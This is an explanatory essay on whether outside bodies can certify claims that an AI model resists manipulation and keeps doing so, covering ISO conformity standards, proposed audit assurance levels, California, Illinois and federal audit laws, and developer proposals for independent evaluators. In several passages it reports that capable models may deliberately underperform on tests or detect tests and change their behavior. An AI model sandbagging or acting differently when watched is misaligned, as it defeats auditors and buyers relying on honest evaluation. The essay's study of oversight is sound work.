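# Third-party attestation of claims that an AI model's behavior stays safe, and how it fails

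## What is claimed, and what it means to attest it

In third-party attestation, a body that neither makes nor uses a product examines it and formally states that it meets certain requirements. Kettles, medical devices, aircraft and company accounts all go through some form of it. AI developers now claim that models on the market behave safely when people try to make them misbehave, and that they will continue to do so. These behavioral stability claims seem to call for the same treatment. Buyers and regulators can rarely check them for themselves, because the developer holds much of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. The question is whether an accredited outside body can vouch for such a claim, and what the claim is worth if none does.

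### One sentence, two claims

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a customer-service model to a telephone company, which connects it to its subscribers' accounts. The developer claims that the model discloses private records in fewer than 1 in 1,000 manipulation attempts, and that this will hold for twelve months. A manipulation attempt is a conversation in which someone tries to get the model to disclose data they have no right to, for instance by posing as the account holder or as a technician running a test. If there are 20,000 such attempts in a year, a rate just under the limit still means close to twenty leaks.

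The developer's sentence contains two claims. The resistance claim is that people trying to manipulate the model will rarely succeed. The retention claim is that this will stay true after updates, fine-tuning (further training on new data) and changes to settings. If p(t) is the probability that an attempt made t months after the sale succeeds, the resistance claim is that p(0) < 0.001, and the retention claim is that p(t) < 0.001 for every t up to 12.

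A tester can check the resistance claim today by making several thousand attempts and counting the leaks, though sampling limits how much those attempts can show about the ones strangers will make. Nobody can test the retention claim on the day of the sale, because it covers the twelve months that follow. Whether it comes true depends partly on what the developer changes during those months and partly on tricks that attackers have not invented yet. The evidence available at the start is indirect: a plan for retesting after updates, the developer's record with earlier versions, and perhaps a contract term that forbids certain changes. This evidence can help a reader judge whether the claim is reasonable, but it can't show that the claim is true.

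### What an attestation is

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC. Conformity assessment is the whole process of showing that something meets specified requirements. Assessors first gather evidence by testing, inspection or audit. A reviewer considers whether the evidence is adequate, and someone then decides whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on that decision, that the object meets them. The statement conveys assurance but does not by itself give the buyer a contractual or legal guarantee.

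An attestation is therefore only as informative as the requirement behind it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe. Buyers of AI can likewise rely on a certificate that doesn't cover the property they care about. ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology* (2025), sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organization uses to run its AI work. A developer may earn that certificate honestly without the telephone company learning how often the model leaks.

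### Who checks whom

Under ISO/IEC 17000, an assessment is first-party when the product's provider carries it out, as when the developer's own test team tests the model. It is second-party when someone with a user interest in the product carries it out, as when the telephone company tries out the model before buying it. It is third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

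Under these definitions, an outside firm that tests on the developer's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party assessment, so hiring red-teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) does not by itself produce a third-party result. The definition of a third party does not depend on who pays. Independence means freedom from another organization's control or authority, and impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. A certifier whose income comes from developers' fees can therefore qualify as a third party, but whether it stays impartial has to be judged from evidence.

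A first-party attestation is called a declaration, and a third-party one is called a certification. Carnahan and Phelps describe declarations as the usual choice where a failure would do little harm, where false declarations carry suitable penalties, or where bad products can be taken off the market. The model in the example meets the last condition better than a kettle would, since its developer can switch it off within minutes, but switching it off does not recover records that have already leaked.

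A buyer who relies on certification needs a reason to trust the certifier. The usual remedy is accreditation, a formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work, but accreditors also need someone to check them.

| What needs checking | Who checks it | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's model | A certifier | The requirements of the certification scheme |
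| The certifier | An accreditor | ISO/IEC 17065 and any rules the scheme adds |
| The accreditor | Other accreditors, through peer evaluation | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| A certificate from abroad | The importing country's government | Equivalence with its own procedures |

ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment* (2012), sets requirements for the competence, consistency and impartiality of bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 17011, *Conformity assessment* (2017), does the same for accreditors, who must be independent of both the certifiers and the certifiers' clients. Only the certifier, or a laboratory working for it, examines the model. Everyone further along the chain assesses other assessors, so an accreditor can find a certifier well run without learning the model's leak rate.

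No higher authority oversees the accreditors in this arrangement. They attest their own compliance with 17011, which Carnahan and Phelps class as a first-party attestation, and peer evaluation provides the outside check. Since January 1, 2026, a single organization, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has run the worldwide system. It operates one recognition arrangement, based on peer evaluations in six regional groups, whose principle the British accreditor UKAS describes as "accredited once, accepted everywhere." The organization replaced two older bodies, one of which, IAF, announced the change in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

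Acceptance of a conformity assessment in every country is an aspiration. Carnahan and Phelps explain that, under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a member country should accept foreign results where possible, provided it is satisfied that they offer assurance equivalent to its own. Governments that want a firmer commitment can sign a mutual recognition agreement, under which one jurisdiction accepts conformity assessments made in another.

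### Truth and plausibility

The difference between resistance and retention corresponds to a distinction in ISO/IEC 17029, *Conformity assessment* (2019), a standard for bodies that confirm claims. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results already obtained is truthful. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use or projected outcome is plausible. A validator considers whether the assumptions, limitations and methods behind the forecast are reasonable. The French accreditor Cofrac explains more plainly that validators check that a company's stated objectives are achievable, while verifiers check that the company has achieved them.

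Suppose a laboratory tried 10,000 times in March to extract private records from the customer-service model and succeeded four times. A verifier can confirm that the attempts took place, that the count is right, and that the model tested was the one named. The promise for the next twelve months can only be validated. A validator might establish that the developer retests after every update, holds back updates that fail, and allows in its forecast for attackers getting better. The validator's statement would then be correct when it was made, even if the model started leaking records in month five.

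Under ISO/IEC 17029, both kinds of statement reflect only the situation at the time they are issued. The standard distinguishes them from certification, which it describes as an attestation of conformity for a defined period. A product certificate for the model could therefore run for the full twelve months, but its expiry date alone is not evidence about the model's behavior in month eleven. The certificate stays valid through surveillance, meaning repeated assessment, and through the client's duty to report changes to the product, which ISO/IEC 17065 gives as an example of a certification requirement.

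A claim also has to be clear enough for different assessors to evaluate it consistently. The developer's claim leaves open whether an attempt is one message or a whole conversation, whether a subscriber's postcode counts as a private record, and how skilled the attackers are. Two honest laboratories could settle these points differently, and one could then find a rate above 1 in 1,000 while the other found a rate below it.

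It is still unsettled how well this framework fits AI. Claims about greenhouse gas emissions are an established use of 17029, which mentions artificial intelligence only as a potential new application. A working draft of guidance for AI certification schemes, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), includes a note that an AI system and a claim about that system are separate objects of assessment. Its drafters had not decided whether the guidance should cover claims, and they worried that "verification and validation" would cause confusion because AI engineers already use the term for a stage in building a system. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more broadly than ISO and IEC do, to mean confirming any specific claim, commitment or property. An auditor who offers to "verify" the twelve-month promise may therefore mean something weaker than a buyer would assume.

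### Why a model is harder to certify than a kettle

Certification programs are usually designed for mass-produced goods. Someone certifying a kettle tests a few samples, may inspect the factory, and relies on the next hundred thousand kettles being much the same. Software is easier in this one respect, because every copy of a model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) is identical, but attesting to a model's behavior is difficult for other reasons.

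A language model typically chooses its words by a weighted random draw, so it can refuse a request for a private record ninety-nine times and reveal the record when the same request is made again. Testing therefore cannot show that the model never leaks private records, but it can support a claim about how often it does, if there are enough trials and they resemble the attempts the claim is meant to cover.

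Someone who buys a kettle wants it to work, but some of the people who talk to the customer-service model want it to fail. Unlike wear and accidents, these attackers adapt to a test standard. Once one of them finds a wording that works, a thousand others can reuse it the same day. The 1 in 1,000 therefore depends partly on the model and partly on who is attacking it and how hard they try.

The maker of a kettle also loses control of it at the sale, whereas the developer of a model can keep changing it. The developer can replace the weights overnight, or change only the rest of the configuration: the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), the filters, the tools it can use, and the reasoning settings. The telephone company may not notice. The developer can fix a flaw as quickly as it can introduce one, but the certificate still describes the version that the certifier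 tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them no longer holds.

The problem of drift was unresolved in the 2024 draft of ISO/IEC's guidance for AI schemes. Under the heading on vulnerabilities, patches and updates, the drafters wrote "Not sure how to tackle this" and asked how far a patch could go before the system needed reassessment. The guidance, now numbered 42007, was still a draft in August 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, gives November 3, 2026 as the end of the public comment period in its catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

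### Where the positions part

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Brundage and colleagues want accredited private auditors, overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that has government-approved standards and can revoke accreditation. Others would keep outside evaluation but have a public body choose the evaluator instead of the developer. Still others would wait, because they think a certificate issued before anyone can measure the property would mislead buyers more than it informed them.

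Six questions divide these positions. Can testers measure resistance to manipulation well enough to certify it? Those who would wait think they can't yet. Does a certificate still describe the deployed model after months of changes? Do auditors tell the truth when the company they audit pays them? If the fee does bias them, does accreditation keep them honest? The case for private auditors requires a yes to at least one of these last two questions, and much of the case for public choice rests on doubt about both. Does recognition across borders preserve the assurance a good certificate gives, or does it let the most lenient accreditor set the standard for everyone? And if the developer's figure comes with no certificate, how much less should the telephone company believe the claim as a result?

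## The case for accredited private auditors

The telephone company in the example can use its own account to try to trick the model, but the developer keeps the test logs, the record of past failures and the plans for the next update private, often for good reasons. People who favor accredited private auditors want a competent outsider, bound to secrecy, to examine this evidence on everyone's behalf and publish a conclusion.

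Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent certification would let the market reward trustworthy systems. Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored California's SB 813, under which the state will designate qualified AI auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants minimum qualifications for anyone who assesses an AI company, because she thinks assessors must demonstrate their independence rather than just declare it.

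Several of these people stand to gain from the system they propose. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. The Brundage paper's co-authors include employees of Fathom, of the testing company UL Solutions, and of the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has its own certification standard. Not every co-author endorses every claim in the paper. These interests are a reason to be careful with claims that few outsiders can judge, such as how soon auditors will be able to detect deception, but they don't make the argument wrong.

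### Why an outsider should see the evidence

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not be enough, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. If the developer explained exactly how its filters recognize someone posing as an account holder, impostors could use the explanation to evade them. Brundage and colleagues also expect public evidence to become less informative over time. Developers may keep some powerful models for internal use or selected customers, so people testing the public product would never see them. More capable models may also deliberately underperform during a test, which is hard to detect from their answers alone.

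Papakonstantinou and colleagues add a commercial reason. A developer that documents its model's weaknesses reveals them to competitors, regulators and people who might sue, which puts it at a disadvantage to developers that keep quiet. An audit can ease this problem because the auditor sees the weaknesses, while the public sees mainly the conclusion.

Developers often test their own models at length, but Brundage and colleagues object that the company deciding whether a model is safe enough also loses money by waiting. Managers may press a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early, and colleagues who have worked together for years may stop questioning one another. To show that outsiders help, they cite government institutes in Britain and the United States that found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. This is good evidence for outside testing but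 weaker evidence for private auditors, because the testers were public bodies.

Buyers also struggle to reward a developer that does more than its rivals. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" argument, in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones with the same marketing discount every claim equally. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. The survey was small and covered investors, not telephone companies, but a buyer with no AI specialists is probably no better at telling two safety claims apart.

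Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors mainly because they think most governments will struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as quickly as the technology changes. They would also rather not concentrate power over AI in one institution. Private firms would conduct the audits, while public authorities would set minimum requirements, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent or misleading work. Financial auditing already divides the work roughly this way, but it failed at Enron and Wirecard, which Brundage and colleagues cite as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. The most serious doubt about the proposal is whether auditors stay honest when the audited company pays them, which a later section discusses.

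Sharing an audit also saves money. If an audit costs $500,000 and the developer has 1,000 business customers, that is $500 per customer, and none of them could test the model properly for that amount. But a public inspectorate could spread its costs in the same way, and confidentiality and self-grading are reasons to use any competent outside auditor, public or private. The case for private firms therefore depends heavily on whether they can grow faster than a public body while being as careful.

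Some of the companies that auditors would examine agree. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill, quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called for a qualified third party to test models above a certain size for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's accompanying proposal suggested exploring licenses for evaluators, along with government or pooled funding to keep them financially independent of any one developer.

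Trade associations have been less supportive, but their objections partly support accreditation. In a letter opposing another California bill, AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups wrote that an auditor's standards, credentials and accountability matter perhaps even more than third-party status. They also described the existing AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent." Supporters of accreditation would argue that the state should therefore build one, while opponents would argue that nobody should rely on it yet.

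Papakonstantinou and colleagues respond to the objection that certification is premature by noting that leading developers already produce much of the evidence, including red-team results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardize and check. But the researchers also warn that capable models increasingly detect tests and adjust their behavior. If a test measures the wrong thing, an honest certifier can confirm that the developer ran it and still leave the buyer misinformed.

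### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit can rule out. Auditors at the lower two levels can find mistakes but are unlikely to uncover fraud, while those at the upper two also look for deliberate deception.

The levels are partly a response to what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which people mistake a correct finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole. An auditor might test the developer's flagship model while the telephone company receives a customized version with weaker safeguards. The developer might relax a filter after the test. A model that refuses to reveal a record in an ordinary chat might reveal it once it has access to a database and other tools. Or the public interface might be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

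| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months, at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

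Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty." In estimating the date for AAL-2, they assumed investment in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. For the two highest levels, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

At AAL-1, one organization or a small team examines a particular system. The auditors query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, and can switch some of the safety filters on and off. They also see a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. They can find dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. They can't be expected to find capabilities that take sophisticated prompting to reveal, everyday practice that departs from the documents, or anything the company sets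 out to hide, because they take most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues concede that this would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields. They describe a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an evaluation organization, as one of the first examples.

AAL-2 relies mainly on direct evidence. Auditors get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, and records of past incidents and computing use. They also check the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, attack the system more heavily, and look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. In the areas they examine, they can detect negligence, cherry-picked results and policies that staff don't follow. They can still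 miss problems elsewhere, as well as secret training runs and sophisticated fraud.

Limited monitoring for changes begins at this level. Auditors check that the model and systems they examined are the ones the company deploys, for instance by comparing statistical signatures of the models' outputs. This check could alert the telephone company if the developer had swapped in a different model, but it wouldn't show whether the new model leaked more records.

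At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years, has full access to the models, and may examine any system, process or decision. Automated tools check for changes in behavior and undisclosed training runs, and certifications lapse or weaken when something important changes. Auditors should be able to find most concealment, major undisclosed training runs, and changes that invalidate earlier findings. They could still fail if someone compromised the monitoring equipment or several parties colluded.

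AAL-4 borrows from arms control. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering, and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving traces. Whistleblowers could collect bounties for revealing hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues want this level to withstand a well-funded company that is trying to cheat, and they suggest using it to verify a future agreement between the United States and China. Auditors might still miss a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography. When the paper was published, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least very difficult.

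Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An audit at either level could provide useful evidence for a resistance claim but much less for a retention claim, because only audits at AAL-3 or above are meant to detect changes that overturn earlier findings. A telephone company that wants assurance about month eleven would therefore need at least an AAL-3 audit, which proponents had not yet made practical.

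The paper specifies accredited auditors only from AAL-2 upward and accepts lighter independence requirements at AAL-1. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

All four levels apply to companies that develop frontier models, not to the telephone company, which adds its own instructions to the model and connects it to subscribers' accounts. Even an excellent audit of the developer would therefore not show how often the finished service leaks. Brundage and colleagues want such deployments assessed separately.

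### California's auditors, and the promise the law dropped

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), so there may be no designated IVO before then.

The agency must consider at least an applicant's ability to assess AI risks and choose suitable measurements, its staff's technical expertise, its handling of conflicts of interest, and its independence from the company it assesses. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, taking into account factors such as misleading audit reports, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses.

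An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates. Neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an auditor can still hope that a satisfied client will come back. Under Brundage and colleagues' framework, an IVO paid by the company it assesses could not carry out an AAL-3 audit.

The law doesn't require companies to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or deploying a model in California. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." The developer can show the court its audit, and the injured person can argue that the audit was poor or missed the problem. Designating an auditor also doesn't mean the state endorses any model.

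Earlier versions of SB 813 were more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes one in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models and withdraw certification from those that fell short. A certified developer would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume it had been careful unless the injured person showed otherwise.

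| | Early version | July 2026 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the auditors | Attorney general | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a new commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
| What the auditors should be able to do | Certify models and decertify failures | Verify that a system has achieved and will maintain an appropriate level of risk | Assess risks and identify suitable metrics and methods |
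| Weight in court | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Relevant but not conclusive | Relevant but not conclusive |

The July draft is the most relevant to behavioral stability claims. In deciding whether an auditor qualified as an IVO, the commission would have considered whether the auditor could verify that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. An auditor can verify that a system has achieved that level, but can only validate a forecast that the system will maintain it. Elsewhere in the draft, the commission's advanced safety standards were to cover whether a system had "achieved and maintained" that level, which an auditor could check against past records.

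The enacted law contains neither phrase. It also drops the commission and its two tiers of standards, which the California Chamber of Commerce had criticized, arguing that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to cover every industry. Legislators may therefore have cut the forecast as part of shrinking the bill, so its removal is weak evidence that they thought auditors couldn't vouch for the future. Either way, California can designate an IVO without asking whether it can support a retention claim, although the agency could add such a criterion.

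The law also defines a covered audit narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit need not measure a model's leak rate.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was meant to complement SB 813 by creating a state registry of AI auditors. The July draft of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law. On July 1, 2026, AB 1405 was on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where the committee holds costly bills until it decides which may proceed. SB 813 as enacted does not depend on AB 1405.

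### Requiring an audit without choosing the auditors

Illinois took nearly the opposite approach. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 315 requires developers of large models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. By July 1, 2026, the legislature had passed the bill, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported, and Governor JB Pritzker had signaled that he would sign it.

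Under SB 315, auditors get access to everything they reasonably need. They must report any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls, and explain their methods and how they manage conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a summary. The audit covers the developer's compliance with its duties on catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't cover the telephone company's leak rate.

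The Illinois bill creates demand for audits and requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." AI auditing has few of these, and the committee's account of the bill includes no license, designation, or other dedicated way of checking who performs the audits. California will check auditors but won't require anyone to hire them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have a federal center license IVOs and would require large frontier developers to engage one twice a year. The center could discipline auditors and refer cases to the attorney general. Ohio had its own IVO proposal, HB 628, and Connecticut had a pilot program under SB 5. TechNet cited both when it argued that developers would soon face several incompatible sets of best practices.

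On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up internal controls and have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the process. The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during deployment as well as training, so the accord comes somewhat closer to covering behavioral claims than the Illinois bill does.

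The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai objects that the signatories never defined who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might even review controls it had helped design.

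The promise now has a deadline. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes a meeting between administration officials and the six companies. As Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. On this timetable, they will choose their auditors before the date set for the standards.

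The European Union has the most developed legal framework for certification, but it covers few of the systems discussed here. Under the EU AI Act, certifiers designated by member states, called notified bodies, assess certain high-risk systems before they go on the market. These include some biometric systems, when the provider hasn't fully applied the recognized standards. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing certification process. For most other high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses the system itself. An ordinary customer-service model would usually not count as high-risk, and the act has no notified-body route for general-purpose models.

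When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, it set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A developer's advertisement that its model complies with the AI Act therefore usually doesn't mean that a notified body has tested it.

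### What a buyer can ask for today

A buyer who doesn't want to wait for legislation can ask for a private certificate. Certifiers working under ISO/IEC 42006 check a company's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate doesn't cover the behavior of any particular model.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten AI governance instruments and rated both 42001 and the EU's rules for high-risk systems "strong" on assurance and on coverage of a system's life cycle. On evidence of real-world impact, they rated 42001 "none" and the EU rules "partial." These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, based on documents, but the "none" for 42001 fits the purpose of a management standard. The certificate may still help the telephone company a little with the retention claim, because a developer with a working procedure for reviewing updates is more likely to notice a new leak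 than one without, even if the certifier never looked for leaks.

AIUC-1, the AI Underwriting Company's standard, comes closer to testing behavior. It applies to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools, and includes technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination, in which an independent auditor reviews how a service company protects its customers' data. Brundage and colleagues point to AIUC's standard as a way for insurers to tell audited models from unaudited ones and offer better terms to businesses that choose audited ones.

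The connection with SOC 2 could matter commercially. No law made SOC 2 widespread. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, it spread because large companies began to demand it from their suppliers, and they expect that AI certification could spread the same way. Cost may limit how far it spreads. Desai, whose firm sells such work, warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps across the market.

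Quarterly retests are better than a single test before the sale, but problems can still go undetected between tests. The customer-service model faces about 5,000 manipulation attempts in three months. If an update the day after a retest raised its leak rate to 1 in 100 attempts, around fifty records could leak before the next test.

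## The case for publicly chosen evaluators, and the case for waiting

Testing a model more often helps only if the tester reports what it finds. In most of the arrangements described so far, the developer chooses the auditor, pays its fee and decides whether to hire it again. Some people think nobody should trust a certificate produced this way and want a public body to choose the auditor or do the testing. Others think nobody should certify the behavior of AI models yet, no matter who chooses the auditor.

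### Taking the choice away from the developer

Suppose two accredited firms offer to test the customer-service model, and developers know that one tends to find many leaks and the other few. Even if the developer can't pay extra for a good result, it can hire the second firm. Over time the lenient firm grows and the strict one loses work, even if neither ever lies.

Some auditors worry about this too. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor at the assessment firm A-LIGN argues that a credible audit market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. A-LIGN would gain from rules that shut out cheap competitors, but that doesn't make the worry unreasonable.

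Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups went further in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety," and asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. They did not say who should pick the auditors.

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh answer that question in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They point out that AI safety claims still depend on tests by the company itself or by vendors it selects, whereas parents would not buy toys that only the manufacturer had certified as safe. Under their plan, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that directly oversees AI auditing firms. It would set minimum standards and accredit the firms that meet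 them. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the accredited auditors and help new auditing firms enter the market, and the clearinghouse would assign each company an auditor.

In the example, the developer would pay its fee and the clearinghouse would choose the firm. A firm that found forty leaks instead of four would not risk losing the developer's business, because the developer would have no say in which firm was hired. The firm would still want to please the clearinghouse, so its incentives would depend largely on whether the clearinghouse rewards careful work or just fast, cheap work.

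The scheme is weak because the fee is optional. A developer can stay out if it expects a bad result, and may leave if it gets one. Large customers could make this costly by refusing to buy models without a clearinghouse audit, but a single telephone company probably can't. Assignment also needs enough qualified firms. If only two can test a certain kind of model, and one of them helped build its safeguards, the clearinghouse is left with only the other.

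Garcia and Siegel Singh give an unusual reason for using private auditors. They think two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have constrained the expertise and independence of federal agencies, and that the agencies' neutral technical oversight will erode as a result. They therefore propose that private firms do the technical work under federal oversight. This would make it harder for an official to dictate a particular finding, but the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so the same official could still pressure it over which firms to accredit.

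### Airplanes, and Anthropic's framework

Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay starts from a different problem, that nobody has to act on a bad test result. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he compares advanced AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the modern economy depends on but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He wants a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that can block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards.

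Amodei's proposal goes further than the clearinghouse because a model that failed its audit could not stay on the market. But it goes less far on the choice of tester, because Amodei asks only for a "qualified third party," which the developer could choose.

Under the framework that Anthropic released with the essay, developers of the most advanced models would have to engage at least one independent evaluator on a regular basis within six months of a law taking effect. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers would have to be free of major conflicts. They would read the company's latest risk report unredacted, use its most capable models, and ask questions that the company would have to answer reasonably.

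The evaluator would then publish a review covering whether the risk report was rigorous, whether the company had good reasons for what it removed from the public version, and whether the evaluator disagreed with any of the report's main claims. Evaluators could not reveal trade secrets or matters of national security, but they could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company had treated them.

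Freedom to publish and pooled funding would both reduce the developer's influence over its auditor. The auditor could report that it had asked for the March test logs and never received them, so the telephone company would learn something even from an inconclusive audit. With money from a common fund, the auditor would not need this developer's fee. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes such a fund, run independently of the companies that pay into it. Assessors would need a track record in red-teaming and strong security practices, and they would use approved methods that could change with the technology. The plan also warns that funding alone is not enough.

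Under Anthropic's framework, though, the developer would still hire the evaluator. The framework says only that the government should explore licensing evaluators. Licensing would limit the choice to competent firms, but a developer could pick the friendliest of them, even if a common fund paid for the evaluation.

It is also unclear how much of this Anthropic would support as law. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the leading House bill and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

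In September Amodei also proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but it could not redact a finding because it was unfavorable.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that several specialists were unconvinced. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he expects auditors who have a desk in the building and go to staff drinks on Fridays to find it hard to criticize their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."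 She also thinks politics and commerce will determine what gets redacted, regardless of the rules. If she and Chiodo are right, changing who pays or appoints the evaluators would not be enough to keep them independent, and the government would probably also have to rotate them.

### What Congress has in front of it

By early December 2026, members of Congress had produced several bills that would give the government a larger role. None had become law.

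The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have overridden some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would have licensed the draft's IVOs. If an IVO found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed in favor of the draft.

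In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and describes duties that increase with the developer's size. Only the largest developers would have to retain a licensed IVO. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

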